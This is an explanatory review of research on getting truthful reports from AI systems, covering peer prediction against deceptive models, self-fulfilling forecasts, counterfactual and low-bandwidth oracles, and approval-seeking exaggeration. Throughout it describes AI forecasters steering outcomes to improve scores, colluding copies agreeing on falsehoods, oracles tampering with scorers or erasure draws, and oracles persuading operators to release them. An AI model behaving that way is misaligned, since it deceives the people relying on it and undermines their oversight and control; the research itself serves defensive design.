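The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can often work out the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert relies more on the source, which increases the reward for helping it and the penalty for misleading it.

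Larger experts can make peer prediction worse. In another comparison, the researchers measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether the answer was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
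| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because a continuous score can't correlate strongly with a right-or-wrong result. The change of sign is more important, because it means that correct answers from the largest expert tended to receive lower peer-prediction scores than incorrect ones. In contrast, the judge of the same size did better than any smaller judge.

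However, size alone doesn't explain the results. In pairs of one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. An expert with 7 billion parameters did well with some much smaller participants.

Qiu and colleagues advise developers to try several experts on questions with known answers and choose the one that works best. This is sensible, but it means the method needs some checked answers in practice. A developer who has them could also consider rewarding models directly based on random checks, as Gao and colleagues propose.

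The scores also tracked accuracy better in some subjects than in others. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that participants' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions might also contribute, since many general knowledge questions have popular wrong answers.

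Another possible reason the scores depart from the theory is that the expert predicts the target's entire response, so the wording and reasoning contribute much more to the score than the final answer does. A source that reaches a false conclusion might therefore still help the expert by writing in the target's style. A perfect expert would discount similarities that it could have predicted anyway, but a model with 135 million parameters may not.

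### What happens when most participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern a participant who deceives alone, and that protecting against collusion remains an open problem. In their appendix, they describe tests with one, two or three deceptive models among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four models deceived, but higher when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models deceived, but the results were mixed when three did.

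The researchers also tested whether one participant would gain by changing its answer while the others kept theirs. With the smaller expert, honest answers received higher rewards on average than deceptive ones in every group, even when the other participants were mostly deceptive. This supports the claim that a lone model has a reason to be honest. But the deceivers had not agreed on which false answers to give. If they had all given the same false answer, an honest answer might have been much less useful for predicting theirs.

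Another test checked whether the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. Half of the participants were deceptive, and they came from three model families. A separate test of more realistic deception used MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through training on human approval rather than from an instruction to deceive. Smaller experts again did better in both tests.

None of these deceptive models had been trained to score well on peer prediction. Most were following an instruction to deceive, and MisleadLM had learned to persuade human evaluators. A model trained to raise its peer-prediction score could behave differently, especially if it trained alongside copies of itself and they could settle on false answers that were easy to predict. Researchers could test this by training several models together on the score, using questions whose answers the researchers know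 but keep out of the reward, and measuring whether accuracy falls as scores rise. There appears to be no published test like this, and no independent replication of the original experiments.

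## What if the prediction changes the outcome?

A proper score makes honesty optimal only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, and public forecasts often do. A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy early and push prices up, while a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called this *performative prediction* in a paper of the same name.

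When a forecaster's report can change the outcome, her credence depends on which report she makes. Her report is honest if it equals the credence she has after making it. Such a report is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still accurate after she announces it.

### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability of p, the chance of a run becomes

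p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so only these three forecasts are accurate once readers have reacted to them. A forecast of 30%, for example, would be inaccurate because it would produce a 25% chance of a run.

Honesty doesn't settle whether the AI should say 10% or 90%, although the bank's survival may depend on it. The Brier score does have preferences:

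| Report | Chance of a run after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Of the three honest reports, 60% has the highest expected penalty because it leaves the outcome hardest to predict. Reporting 100% gives the lowest expected penalty, but it is inaccurate and makes a run very likely. An AI that cared only about its score would cause that run in order to lower its expected penalty by 0.036 compared with the honest forecast of 10%.

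The report of 100% is what Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other report has a better expected score once we count its effect on the outcome. A report is *performatively stable* if it has the best expected score given the outcomes it brings about. The report of 100% is not stable, because a forecaster who has announced it would rather have said 94.6%. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

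### Why a slight exaggeration pays

The optimal report can be inaccurate even when there is only one fixed point and the forecaster has little influence. Suppose that after a report of p, the chance of rain in a company's sales figures (a bad quarter, say) is

f = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8).

The only accurate forecast of a bad quarter is then 0.8. Raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by only 2 points, perhaps because the higher forecast scares a few customers.

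The expected Brier penalty is still the squared inaccuracy plus the uncertainty of the outcome, (p − f)² + f(1 − f), but the forecaster's report now affects the uncertainty too. An honest report of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. If she reports 0.9, the true chance becomes 0.82 and her expected penalty is 0.0064 + 0.1476 = 0.154, the lowest available. A report of 1, which claims certainty, has an expected penalty of 0.16, the same as the honest report.

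A small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty for inaccuracy, because squaring a small error makes it tiny. Moving from 0.8 to 0.81 adds 0.00006 to the first term and takes 0.0012 off the second. Further exaggeration improves the score until the first term grows as fast as the second shrinks.

Changing the score doesn't remove the problem. For any strictly proper score and any fixed point that gives every outcome some probability, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which that point is the only accurate forecast but a different report scores better. They also prove that if we draw the relationship between reports and outcomes at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the probability that an optimal report is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that rule out some outcome. On a yes-or-no question, an optimal report is a fixed point only if a small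 change in the report wouldn't affect the outcome, or if the score's convex curve is flat at that point, which for the Brier score happens at 50%.

### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no question, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has an error of

influence × (slope of G ÷ curvature of G),

where G is the score's convex curve and the influence is the change in the true chance per unit change in the report. For the Brier score, the ratio in brackets is the report's distance from 0.5. In the sales example, this gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the gap between 0.9 and 0.82.

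A report can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so the error under the Brier score can't exceed half the influence, or 10 percentage points in this example. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the influence, or 4.5 points. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, some cases reach these limits whenever the influence is 0.5 or less. With stronger influence, the largest error shrinks because the outcome follows the report more closely and the report can't go beyond 0 or 1.

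When a prediction can change the outcome, the optimal report under the Brier score is often exactly 0 or 1 even though the true chance is neither. This would badly mislead anyone who needs to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. The log score's infinite penalty prevents this, although its optimal reports can still misstate the odds of rare events considerably.

### A score that keeps the error small

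The formula suggests that, for yes-or-no questions, the designer can reduce the error by choosing a curve with a small slope relative to its curvature. If G(p) is the exponential curve e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. To keep the error within 1 percentage point when the influence is 0.2, K must be at least 20.

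The stakes then become very uneven. With K at 20, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 28 times as much at a credence of two-thirds as at one-half, and about 22,000 times as much at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They warn that a model trained on such a score might forecast much less accurately where the stakes are low.

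The exponential score also rewards some accurate forecasts more than others. Its curve rises from left to right, so in the bank example an accurate forecast of 90% scores higher than an accurate forecast of 10%. The mirror image of this score would reverse that order. A developer could choose whichever score rewards the safer answer more, but only if they knew in advance which answer was safer.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship between the report and the true probabilities that stays within a given limit on influence. The forecaster can now misreport along a line on which all honest reports would have the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which moving the report along this line moves the true probabilities towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The unavoidable error they establish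 applies to every proper score, but it is small, about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak.

Errors under the Brier score can be much larger. In a simulation with five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear relationships between reports and outcomes, and found the optimal report for 948 of them within a two-minute time limit. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The error depended somewhat more on where the fixed point lay than on how much influence the forecaster had. The simulation used ideal forecasters in randomly generated worlds, so we can't infer from it how large a trained model's errors would be.

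### Training that takes the outcome as given

A developer can instead change how the system improves its score. Suppose the forecaster in the sales example announces 0.9, observes that 82% of quarters are bad, and adopts 0.82 as her next forecast. The true chance then becomes 0.804, and 0.8008 after another round. Each time, she chooses the best report for the outcomes she has seen and ignores how the new report will change later outcomes. This process, called repeated retraining, converges to the only fixed point whenever the influence stays below 1.

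In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50% gives 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%. Retraining from 65% ends at 90%. Forecasts move away from 60% because the influence there is about 1.2, so any small error grows. The starting forecast may therefore lead to a bank run, even though the system doesn't select one to improve its score.

The choice of training algorithm matters for the same reason. Supervised learning adjusts a report to fit a recorded outcome, without accounting for the report's effect on that outcome. Under suitable conditions, this leads to fixed points, where the report matches the outcome probabilities it produces. Reinforcement learning reinforces reports that earn high scores, so if reports affect outcomes, it can reinforce a report for making the world more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a developer could accidentally reintroduce this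 incentive, for example by searching for the training settings that produce the highest total score.

*No-regret learning* also leads to accurate forecasts under the right definition of regret. After each outcome, we compare the forecaster's score with what the best alternative forecast would have scored on the same outcomes, ignoring how the alternative would have changed them. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, her average regret shrinks to zero exactly when her average error does, though she may still move between fixed points. If we instead judged each alternative by the outcomes it would have caused, only performatively optimal forecasts would avoid regret.

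A prediction market can have a similar effect if all its traders are small. Suppose each trader supplies 1% of the capital and the public responds to the weighted average of their forecasts. A trader's influence in the sales example is then 0.002 instead of 0.2, so she could not benefit from exaggerating if it made her forecast wrong by 0.1 percentage points or more. If one trader dominates, the market forecast can be wrong even though the small traders' forecasts are accurate. A market of small traders can also settle on a harmful fixed point. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a public market price could change behaviour and make the predicted outcome more likely, but treats the size of this effect as an open question.

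All these methods work only if a fixed point exists. One always exists if the true probabilities change continuously with the report, but it may not if people react at a threshold. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Every forecast is then wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100%.

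*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, however people respond to predictions, a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In the outbreak example, a system could forecast 50% half the time and 51% the other half. Outbreaks would follow half of its forecasts, and no constant forecast would have scored noticeably better on those outcomes. But an outbreak would follow every 50% forecast and no 51% forecast, so this kind of stability doesn't make each individual forecast honest.

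### Penalties for misreporting

Developers might also try to deter manipulation directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected cost to the forecaster grows with the distance between her report and the original probability. In the sales example, suppose the expected cost is A times the square of that distance. Her best report is then

0.8 + 0.12/(2A + 1.2).

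Without an audit this is 0.9, and an audit with A = 5.4 lowers it to 0.81. No finite penalty lowers it to exactly 0.8, because near the honest report, small changes in the report barely affect either the audit penalty or the score lost to inaccuracy. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper score and every original probability other than 0, 0.5 and 1.

Whether a forecaster gains by overstating or understating her confidence depends on how people react to the forecast. If a confident forecast makes an election closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home, she scores better by understating her confidence. A designer who doesn't know how the public will react therefore can't assume that the forecast is exaggerated and correct for that.

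Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying entirely on the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from making the world more predictable, and she minimises her expected penalty by reporting honestly. Her position is like that of a salaried expert who may have to hand over her working papers. As Chan acknowledges, this is harder to apply to an AI, because it is unclear how to impose the penalty and because the audit must detect how far the report is from the right probability. If a developer could detect that reliably, they might not need the forecast.

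### Forecasts that say "if"

If a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reactions, a forecaster can avoid self-defeating forecasts by making a separate forecast for each reaction. In the outbreak example, she could say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true whatever officials do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) develops this idea and proves that, if we know only which variables affect which, we can't be sure an accurate conditional forecast exists unless its conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. A forecast conditional on distancing would not meet this requirement if its announcement also frightened people into staying at home.

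Even when conditional forecasts exist, other forecasts may score better. A forecaster may still gain by steering people towards whichever condition makes the outcome easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't prevent this in general.

One of their remedies removes the reward for predictability. If the same forecast applies to several independent cases, a developer can estimate the uncertainty of the outcome from the results and subtract it from the Brier penalty. With two cases, the corrected penalty is the product of the two errors, (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Its expected value is (p − f)². In the sales example, a report of 0.9 would have an expected penalty of 0.0064, and an honest report of 0.8 would have an expected penalty of 0.

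The correction works with as few as two cases for each condition, although the penalty will then vary widely by chance. It suits forecasts about many similar patients or shops better than a forecast of a single election or bank run. It makes all fixed points equally good for the forecaster, who therefore has no incentive to bring about a particular one or to avoid a disastrous one.

### Making forecasters compete

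*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the reward for predictability by scoring forecasters against one another. Each forecaster's reward is her proper score minus the average score of the others on the same outcome. A more predictable outcome helps them all equally, so nobody gains an advantage by causing it.

In the sales example, suppose the public responds to the average of two forecasts, an exaggerated one of 0.9 and another of 0.8. The true chance becomes 0.81. The expected Brier penalty is 0.162 for the exaggerator and 0.154 for the other forecaster, so the exaggerator does worse by 0.008. Both penalties include 0.1539 from the uncertainty of the outcome, which cancels out in the comparison.

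In Hudson's theorem, forecasters predict what would follow from each available action, and a decision-maker then chooses the action with the most attractive forecast. With at least two forecasters, everyone reporting honestly is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest, though forecasts for the other actions may not be. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at such an incentive by accident.

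This competition resists one form of collusion that is a problem for peer prediction. Copies of a model can't all earn more by agreeing on a falsehood, because their rewards always add up to the same total. For the same reason, they wouldn't earn less if they all made the same mistake. The proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves forecasters with different information to future work.

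Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training calculation deliberately included each forecast's effect on the decision. Networks trained on the ordinary log score learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results both continued to improve.

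In a second experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive did, while competition between identical copies worked only as well as removing the incentive. Hudson suggests the different versions helped because they led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

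### Do trained models use their influence?

People respond to AI forecasts, even poor ones. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants made the same choice five times and learned after each round whether an AI had predicted it correctly. The AI never updated its predictions, but participants changed their behaviour in ways that made the predictions more accurate, which an observer could have mistaken for an improvement in the AI.

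The experiment shows that a forecaster could gain by influencing outcomes, but it doesn't show that models learn to try. Hudson lists several ways they might. A model could learn to compare possible reports by their expected scores, taking into account how each report would affect the outcome. Developers or customers could repeatedly select the models with the best records, including some that did well because their forecasts influenced outcomes. A model trained only on past events could begin to use its influence once it recognises that people are acting on its forecasts.

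We have little direct evidence about any of these routes in language models. Hudson's networks learned to steer outcomes because the experiment built that incentive into their training, and no published study appears to show a language model learning to steer outcomes from its forecasting score. Most of the forecasting models discussed earlier trained on events that had already happened, so manipulation could not have improved their scores. We can therefore infer little from their good behaviour in those tests about what they would do if people acted on their forecasts and the results fed back into training.

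## Does it help to score only the answers nobody reads?

A forecaster can gain by influencing the outcome only if people react to her forecast and the outcome then determines her score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a *counterfactual oracle* that is rewarded only for answers nobody reads, so no answer can both influence people and earn a reward.

They were worried about escape as well as exaggerated forecasts. They assumed that an oracle might be far more intelligent than its users, might gain by escaping their control, and might know a message that would persuade them to release it. If the operators never rewarded the oracle and always switched it off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing from such a message, but nothing from a useful answer either.

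### The reward for an unread answer

Suppose someone asks what a company's share price will be in three months.

1. The oracle gives an answer.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it. With some small probability, the draw produces an *erasure event* and the answer stays hidden.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits three months, looks up the price in a source chosen in advance, and gives the oracle a proper score.
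4. Without an erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

If F is the price, o the answer and S the proper score, the reward is S(F, o) after an erasure and zero otherwise. If the probability of erasure is ε, the expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure].

The answer can't change ε, and it can't change the price after an erasure, because nobody has read it. The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the price it expects if nobody reads the answer. An escape message would reach people only when the reward was already fixed at zero, and it would score badly if the draw erased it.

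In the earlier bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 15% if the newspaper publishes no forecast. An ordinary AI trained on the Brier score did best by forecasting 100% and causing a run. A counterfactual oracle has an expected penalty after an erasure of 0.1275 if it answers 15% and 0.85 if it answers 100%, so it answers 15%. Once readers see that forecast, the chance of a run falls to about 12.5%, so the forecast is honest only as an answer to "what would happen if nobody read this?"

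The proof requires that the oracle cannot tell whether its answer will be erased. If it could tell that people would read its answer, every possible answer would earn zero, so the reward would give it no incentive to be honest. This would happen with urgent questions, for example, if the operators promised never to erase them and the oracle could recognise them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the oracle choose an outcome and state its probability. One reward that meets their conditions has the same formula as the RLCR reward, which Damani and colleagues used to train language models eight years later.

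### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees a forecast. If people see one, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased answers.

The network's average squared error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on read answers did not. For a company with an unread profit of 10, the trained network answers 10. Once people read that answer, the profit becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 13, so the answer is 3 too low. Even a network that had learned every unread profit exactly would have an average squared error of about 19 on read answers.

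Such a simple network can't plan, so the experiment illustrates which answer the reward favours but doesn't test whether a capable model would try to steer events.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". It assumes that nobody reads it, which anyone reading it knows is false. The objection matters most when people would react strongly to the answer. For the company above, the only forecast that would remain accurate after publication is 17.5, far from the oracle's answer of 10.

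For warnings, however, it is often right to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. In the earlier outbreak example, no published forecast could be accurate, but a counterfactual oracle can still correctly answer that an outbreak is certain if nobody reads the forecast. The officials can act on that answer if they know it describes what would happen if nobody read it.

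Heitzig instead proposes reporting a range that takes readers' reactions into account. The rule for choosing the range is fixed in advance so that the system can't choose among several self-fulfilling answers. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the outcome that repeated forecasting would eventually reach. For the company above, it would be 10 to 17.5 if people's reaction to a range falls between their reactions to the numbers in it. The system has to predict how people would react to reports it never makes, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

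### Which incentive disappears

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for a system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and other nodes for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that the first node affects the second, while a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides. If a path of arrows runs from a decision through some part of the world to a reward, the system may have an incentive to influence that part of the world.

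In a causal influence diagram of an ordinary oracle, the answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the reward. The oracle can therefore raise its reward by changing the world to fit its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with a twin diagram, which contains an actual world where people read the answer and a counterfactual world where nobody does. The answer still affects the actual world, but the reward depends only on the answer and the counterfactual world. The oracle therefore has an incentive to predict the counterfactual world but none to influence the actual one.

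*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) applies the same analysis to the random draw. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so nothing can affect it. When the answer stays hidden, the oracle would still gain by changing the world, but it has no way to do so. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational system that considers only what its decision causes. It also assumes that the arrows in the diagram match the real causal links. If an employee peeks at an erased answer and trades on it, the answer can again affect the reward through the world.

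### Erasure inside a planning model

Holtman's design only simulates the erasure. The oracle learns a model of the world, and its designers alter a copy of that model so that people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle writes. The oracle chooses the answer that best predicts events in the altered copy, then displays it on a real screen, so people can read every answer.

The oracle must predict what people do when they see a blank screen, but this never happens in reality, so it has no direct evidence to learn from. Random erasures would supply some. Holtman suggests that the oracle could instead learn from times when people received an answer to a different question, if that answer told them nothing about the current one. This may be hard to ensure, since a forecast about one bank can affect confidence in another. Designers would also need a system with a separate planning model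 that they can alter, and an ordinary language model does not have one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related approach for models that predict what they would observe under stated conditions. The developer asks the model to predict what would happen in a world where a random number generator has told people to ignore the model's output. As with Holtman's oracle, the prediction's accuracy depends on how well the model generalizes to a situation it has rarely or never observed.

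### Is this ordinary supervised learning?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward function at all. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it did not. A system that predicts the next observation in a sequence can do the same job if it always assumes its answer will stay hidden.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the design as a form of supervised learning, where the correct answers are called *labels*. The oracle's output must not influence the labels, training must continue for as long as people use the oracle, and the questions used for training must be chosen at random. An erasure event is the selection of a question for training.

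Dai takes the argument for random selection from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Models usually train on past data, which may differ from the questions they are asked later. If the training questions are selected after the model has answered, in a way it can't predict, they are a fair sample of all the questions it is asked. On average, then, a model that does well in training also does well in use.

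In the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, Dai argued that the practical version amounts to training a model in isolation and then deploying it, which is nothing new. This description seems right, but ordinary training usually lacks the continuing random selection.

### What the operators have to get right

The oracle learns slowly because most answers earn no score. With an erasure probability of 1%, it takes about a million questions to get 10,000 scored answers. The incentive per question also shrinks. At a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.9 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.04 if every answer is scored, but by only 0.0004 if 1% are. Participants in *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that all the zero rewards could mislead a learning algorithm. They suggested skipping the update whenever people read the answer, and training the oracle on other data first.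 More frequent erasures would also speed up learning, but the people asking the questions would lose more answers.

Every question must also have an outcome that an automated system can check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only on the oracle's advice, there is no outcome to score when the draw hides the answer, so the oracle's answers are uninformative. The design therefore gives the oracle no incentive to be honest about questions that nobody can resolve.

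Operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting what happens when people read the second's answer. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the same problem can arise without this mistake. Suppose two newspapers each have their own oracle with its own random draw, and the public reacts to either forecast as described above. Both oracles start by answering 10 for the company whose profit is 10 if nobody reads a forecast. When the draw erases the first oracle's answer, readers usually still see the second's, so the profit is 13 and the first oracle learns to answer 13. When the draw later erases the second oracle's answer, readers see the first's 13 and the profit is 14.8.

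The two answers keep rising towards 17.5, the self-fulfilling forecast, although neither oracle earns a reward for an answer that people read. If the newspapers shared one random draw and erased both answers together, both oracles would continue to answer 10. Everyone whose oracle predicts the same event would have to cooperate to do this.

Finally, the scoring system must be secure. Dai first thought that simply having a program compare the answer with an independently produced label would rule out cheating. Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical system that a capable oracle might influence. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than when people see the output, but later accepted that even an oracle trying to match the true label might try to change that label. The random draw also needs protection, because under a squared-error penalty an inaccurate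 answer scores below zero after an erasure but zero if people read it. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore avoid erasures.

### Restricting the answers instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". A list this short leaves little room for a message that could persuade people to help the oracle escape.

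People always read the answer before the outcome determines the reward, so this oracle can still earn reward by making a self-fulfilling prediction. For example, answering "yes" might be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this oracle for questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

The low-bandwidth oracle can answer some questions that an automated system couldn't score. For example, a funder who wants to know which research project is most promising could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out in the funder's judgment. This gives the oracle an incentive to satisfy the funder, which is an incentive to be honest only if the funder judges well.

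Several short answers can add up to a dangerous one. If operators consider 5 bits safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Unless the operators can check and reward the first half before requesting the second, each oracle could contribute half of a 10-bit message that gets them both released.

### Would the oracle still steer when people read its answers?

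In the discussion *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, one participant argued that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling predictions exist even if it had never seen one in training. But knowing about them doesn't give the model a reason to use them.

Suppose a model has learned to choose answers that match what happens. If people read 99% of its answers, it would do best to answer about 17 for the company whose profit would be 10 if nobody read the answer. Whenever the random draw erased that answer, the answer would be wrong by about 7, and training would push the model back towards 10. Training only on past events would not provide this correction, because the answers could not have affected those events. The random draw is therefore an improvement over training only on past events, as long as the model can't predict the draw.

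The correction is weaker for rare behaviour. If a model gives a manipulative answer to one question in 100,000, it will give about ten such answers in a million questions. With a 1% erasure rate, the chance that any of them is scored is only about 10%.

A model might also do worse on one question to do better on later ones. Evan Hubinger, commenting on Dai's post, noted that developers would directly encourage this if they selected models by their results over many questions. He thought it could also arise without such selection, because a model that optimizes for more than the current question might be easier for training to find. Dai doubted this, since each training step adjusts the model to do better on the current question and should weaken any tendency to do worse on it for later gain.

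## What if the reporter gains from something other than its score?

The guarantees so far assume that the reporter wants only a good score. A bribed referee also wants the bribe, and a designer who doesn't know about the bribe can't offset it. Many outside stakes are less secret because the designer creates them. For example, a report may earn the reporter permission to act, determine which option people choose, or put the reporter ahead of its rivals.

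### Reports that earn approval

Suppose an AI agent reports the probability that an action it proposes will succeed. It receives a Brier penalty, but it also gains 0.04 if it reports 0.8 or more, because the operator then lets it act. If its credence is 0.7, reporting 0.8 raises its expected penalty by 0.1², or 0.01, which is less than the gain. If its credence is 0.5, the same report raises the expected penalty by 0.09, so it does better by reporting honestly. At a credence of 0.6, the gain and the added penalty are equal. Agents with credences between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore report 0.8, and all others report honestly.

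*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. The mayor can keep the forecaster honest by paying him a proper score, plus an amount equal to that gain whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. Both decisions are then worth the same to him, so only the score gives him a reason to prefer one report to another.

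The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains. If her estimate is slightly wrong, she can still limit how far the forecaster misreports, as Boutilier shows. For example, if it is wrong by at most 0.01 on the scale of the Brier score, the forecaster will never misreport by more than 0.1, because a larger lie would worsen the expected score by more than 0.01.

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an operator who can't make such payments and controls only how the chance of approval depends on the report. Suppose a success is worth 2 to the operator, a failure −3, and withholding approval 0. The operator should approve agents whose credence is above 0.6 and reject the rest. But only approval rules that ignore the report keep every agent honest, and the operator can't use those rules to tell good proposals from bad ones.

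Even a gradual rule leads to misreporting. If the chance of approval equals the report, agents add 0.02 to their credences, except near 1. Readers could correct for this by subtracting 0.02. But an agent with a credence of 0.5 would still get approval 52% of the time, even though its actions lose the operator 0.5 on average. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the operator's best rule is never a straight line like this one. It has to separate agents just above 0.6 from those just below, which gives some of them a reason to exaggerate by different amounts.

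### Setting the bar above the break-even point

The operator can allow for this exaggeration by setting a higher bar. If it approves every report of 0.6 or more, agents with credences as low as 0.4 will report 0.6 and get approval. If it sets the bar at 0.8, as in the first example, only agents with credences above 0.6 gain by reaching it. The operator then approves exactly the agents it would have approved if it could read their credences.

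Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve*. It is the report at which an agent with the break-even credence would lose as much from exaggerating as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier score, the reserve is the break-even credence plus the square root of the value of approval, here 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8. Under the log score, with the same break-even credence and value of approval, it is about 0.731. The reserve doesn't depend on how many agents are confident and how many are not.

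The chance of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 100% at the reserve. In the Brier example, it can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 100% at 0.8. If the operator must use a gentler slope, sorting is no longer perfect, but a small shortfall causes very little loss because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

No threshold for approval works if the agent values approval too much. An agent with a credence of 0.6 lowers its expected score by only 0.16 when it claims certainty, so it will claim certainty if approval is worth more than that. If approval is worth 0.32, the operator can still separate agents with credences above 0.6 from those below by approving a random half of the reports of 100% and no others. This problem doesn't arise under the log score, because an agent that claims certainty without being certain risks an infinite penalty.

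A developer could create an approval bonus by accident. Suppose a model reports the probability that a new system is safe to release, and its raters prefer reports that let the release go ahead. The developer could raise the probability required for release, but would need to know how much training rewarded approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth 0.09 and the developer assumes 0.04, the model will clear a threshold of 0.8 whenever its credence is above 0.5.

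Even with the right bar, reports are still inflated. If credences between 0.6 and 0.8 are equally common and well calibrated, reports of exactly 0.8 come true only 70% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this is harmless if the report is used only to decide on approval, but not if someone else relies on the number, such as an insurer setting a premium. A developer who needs accurate numbers should make approval less rewarding. If approval were worth only 0.0025 to the reporter, the bar would be 0.65 and no report would be inflated by more than 0.05.

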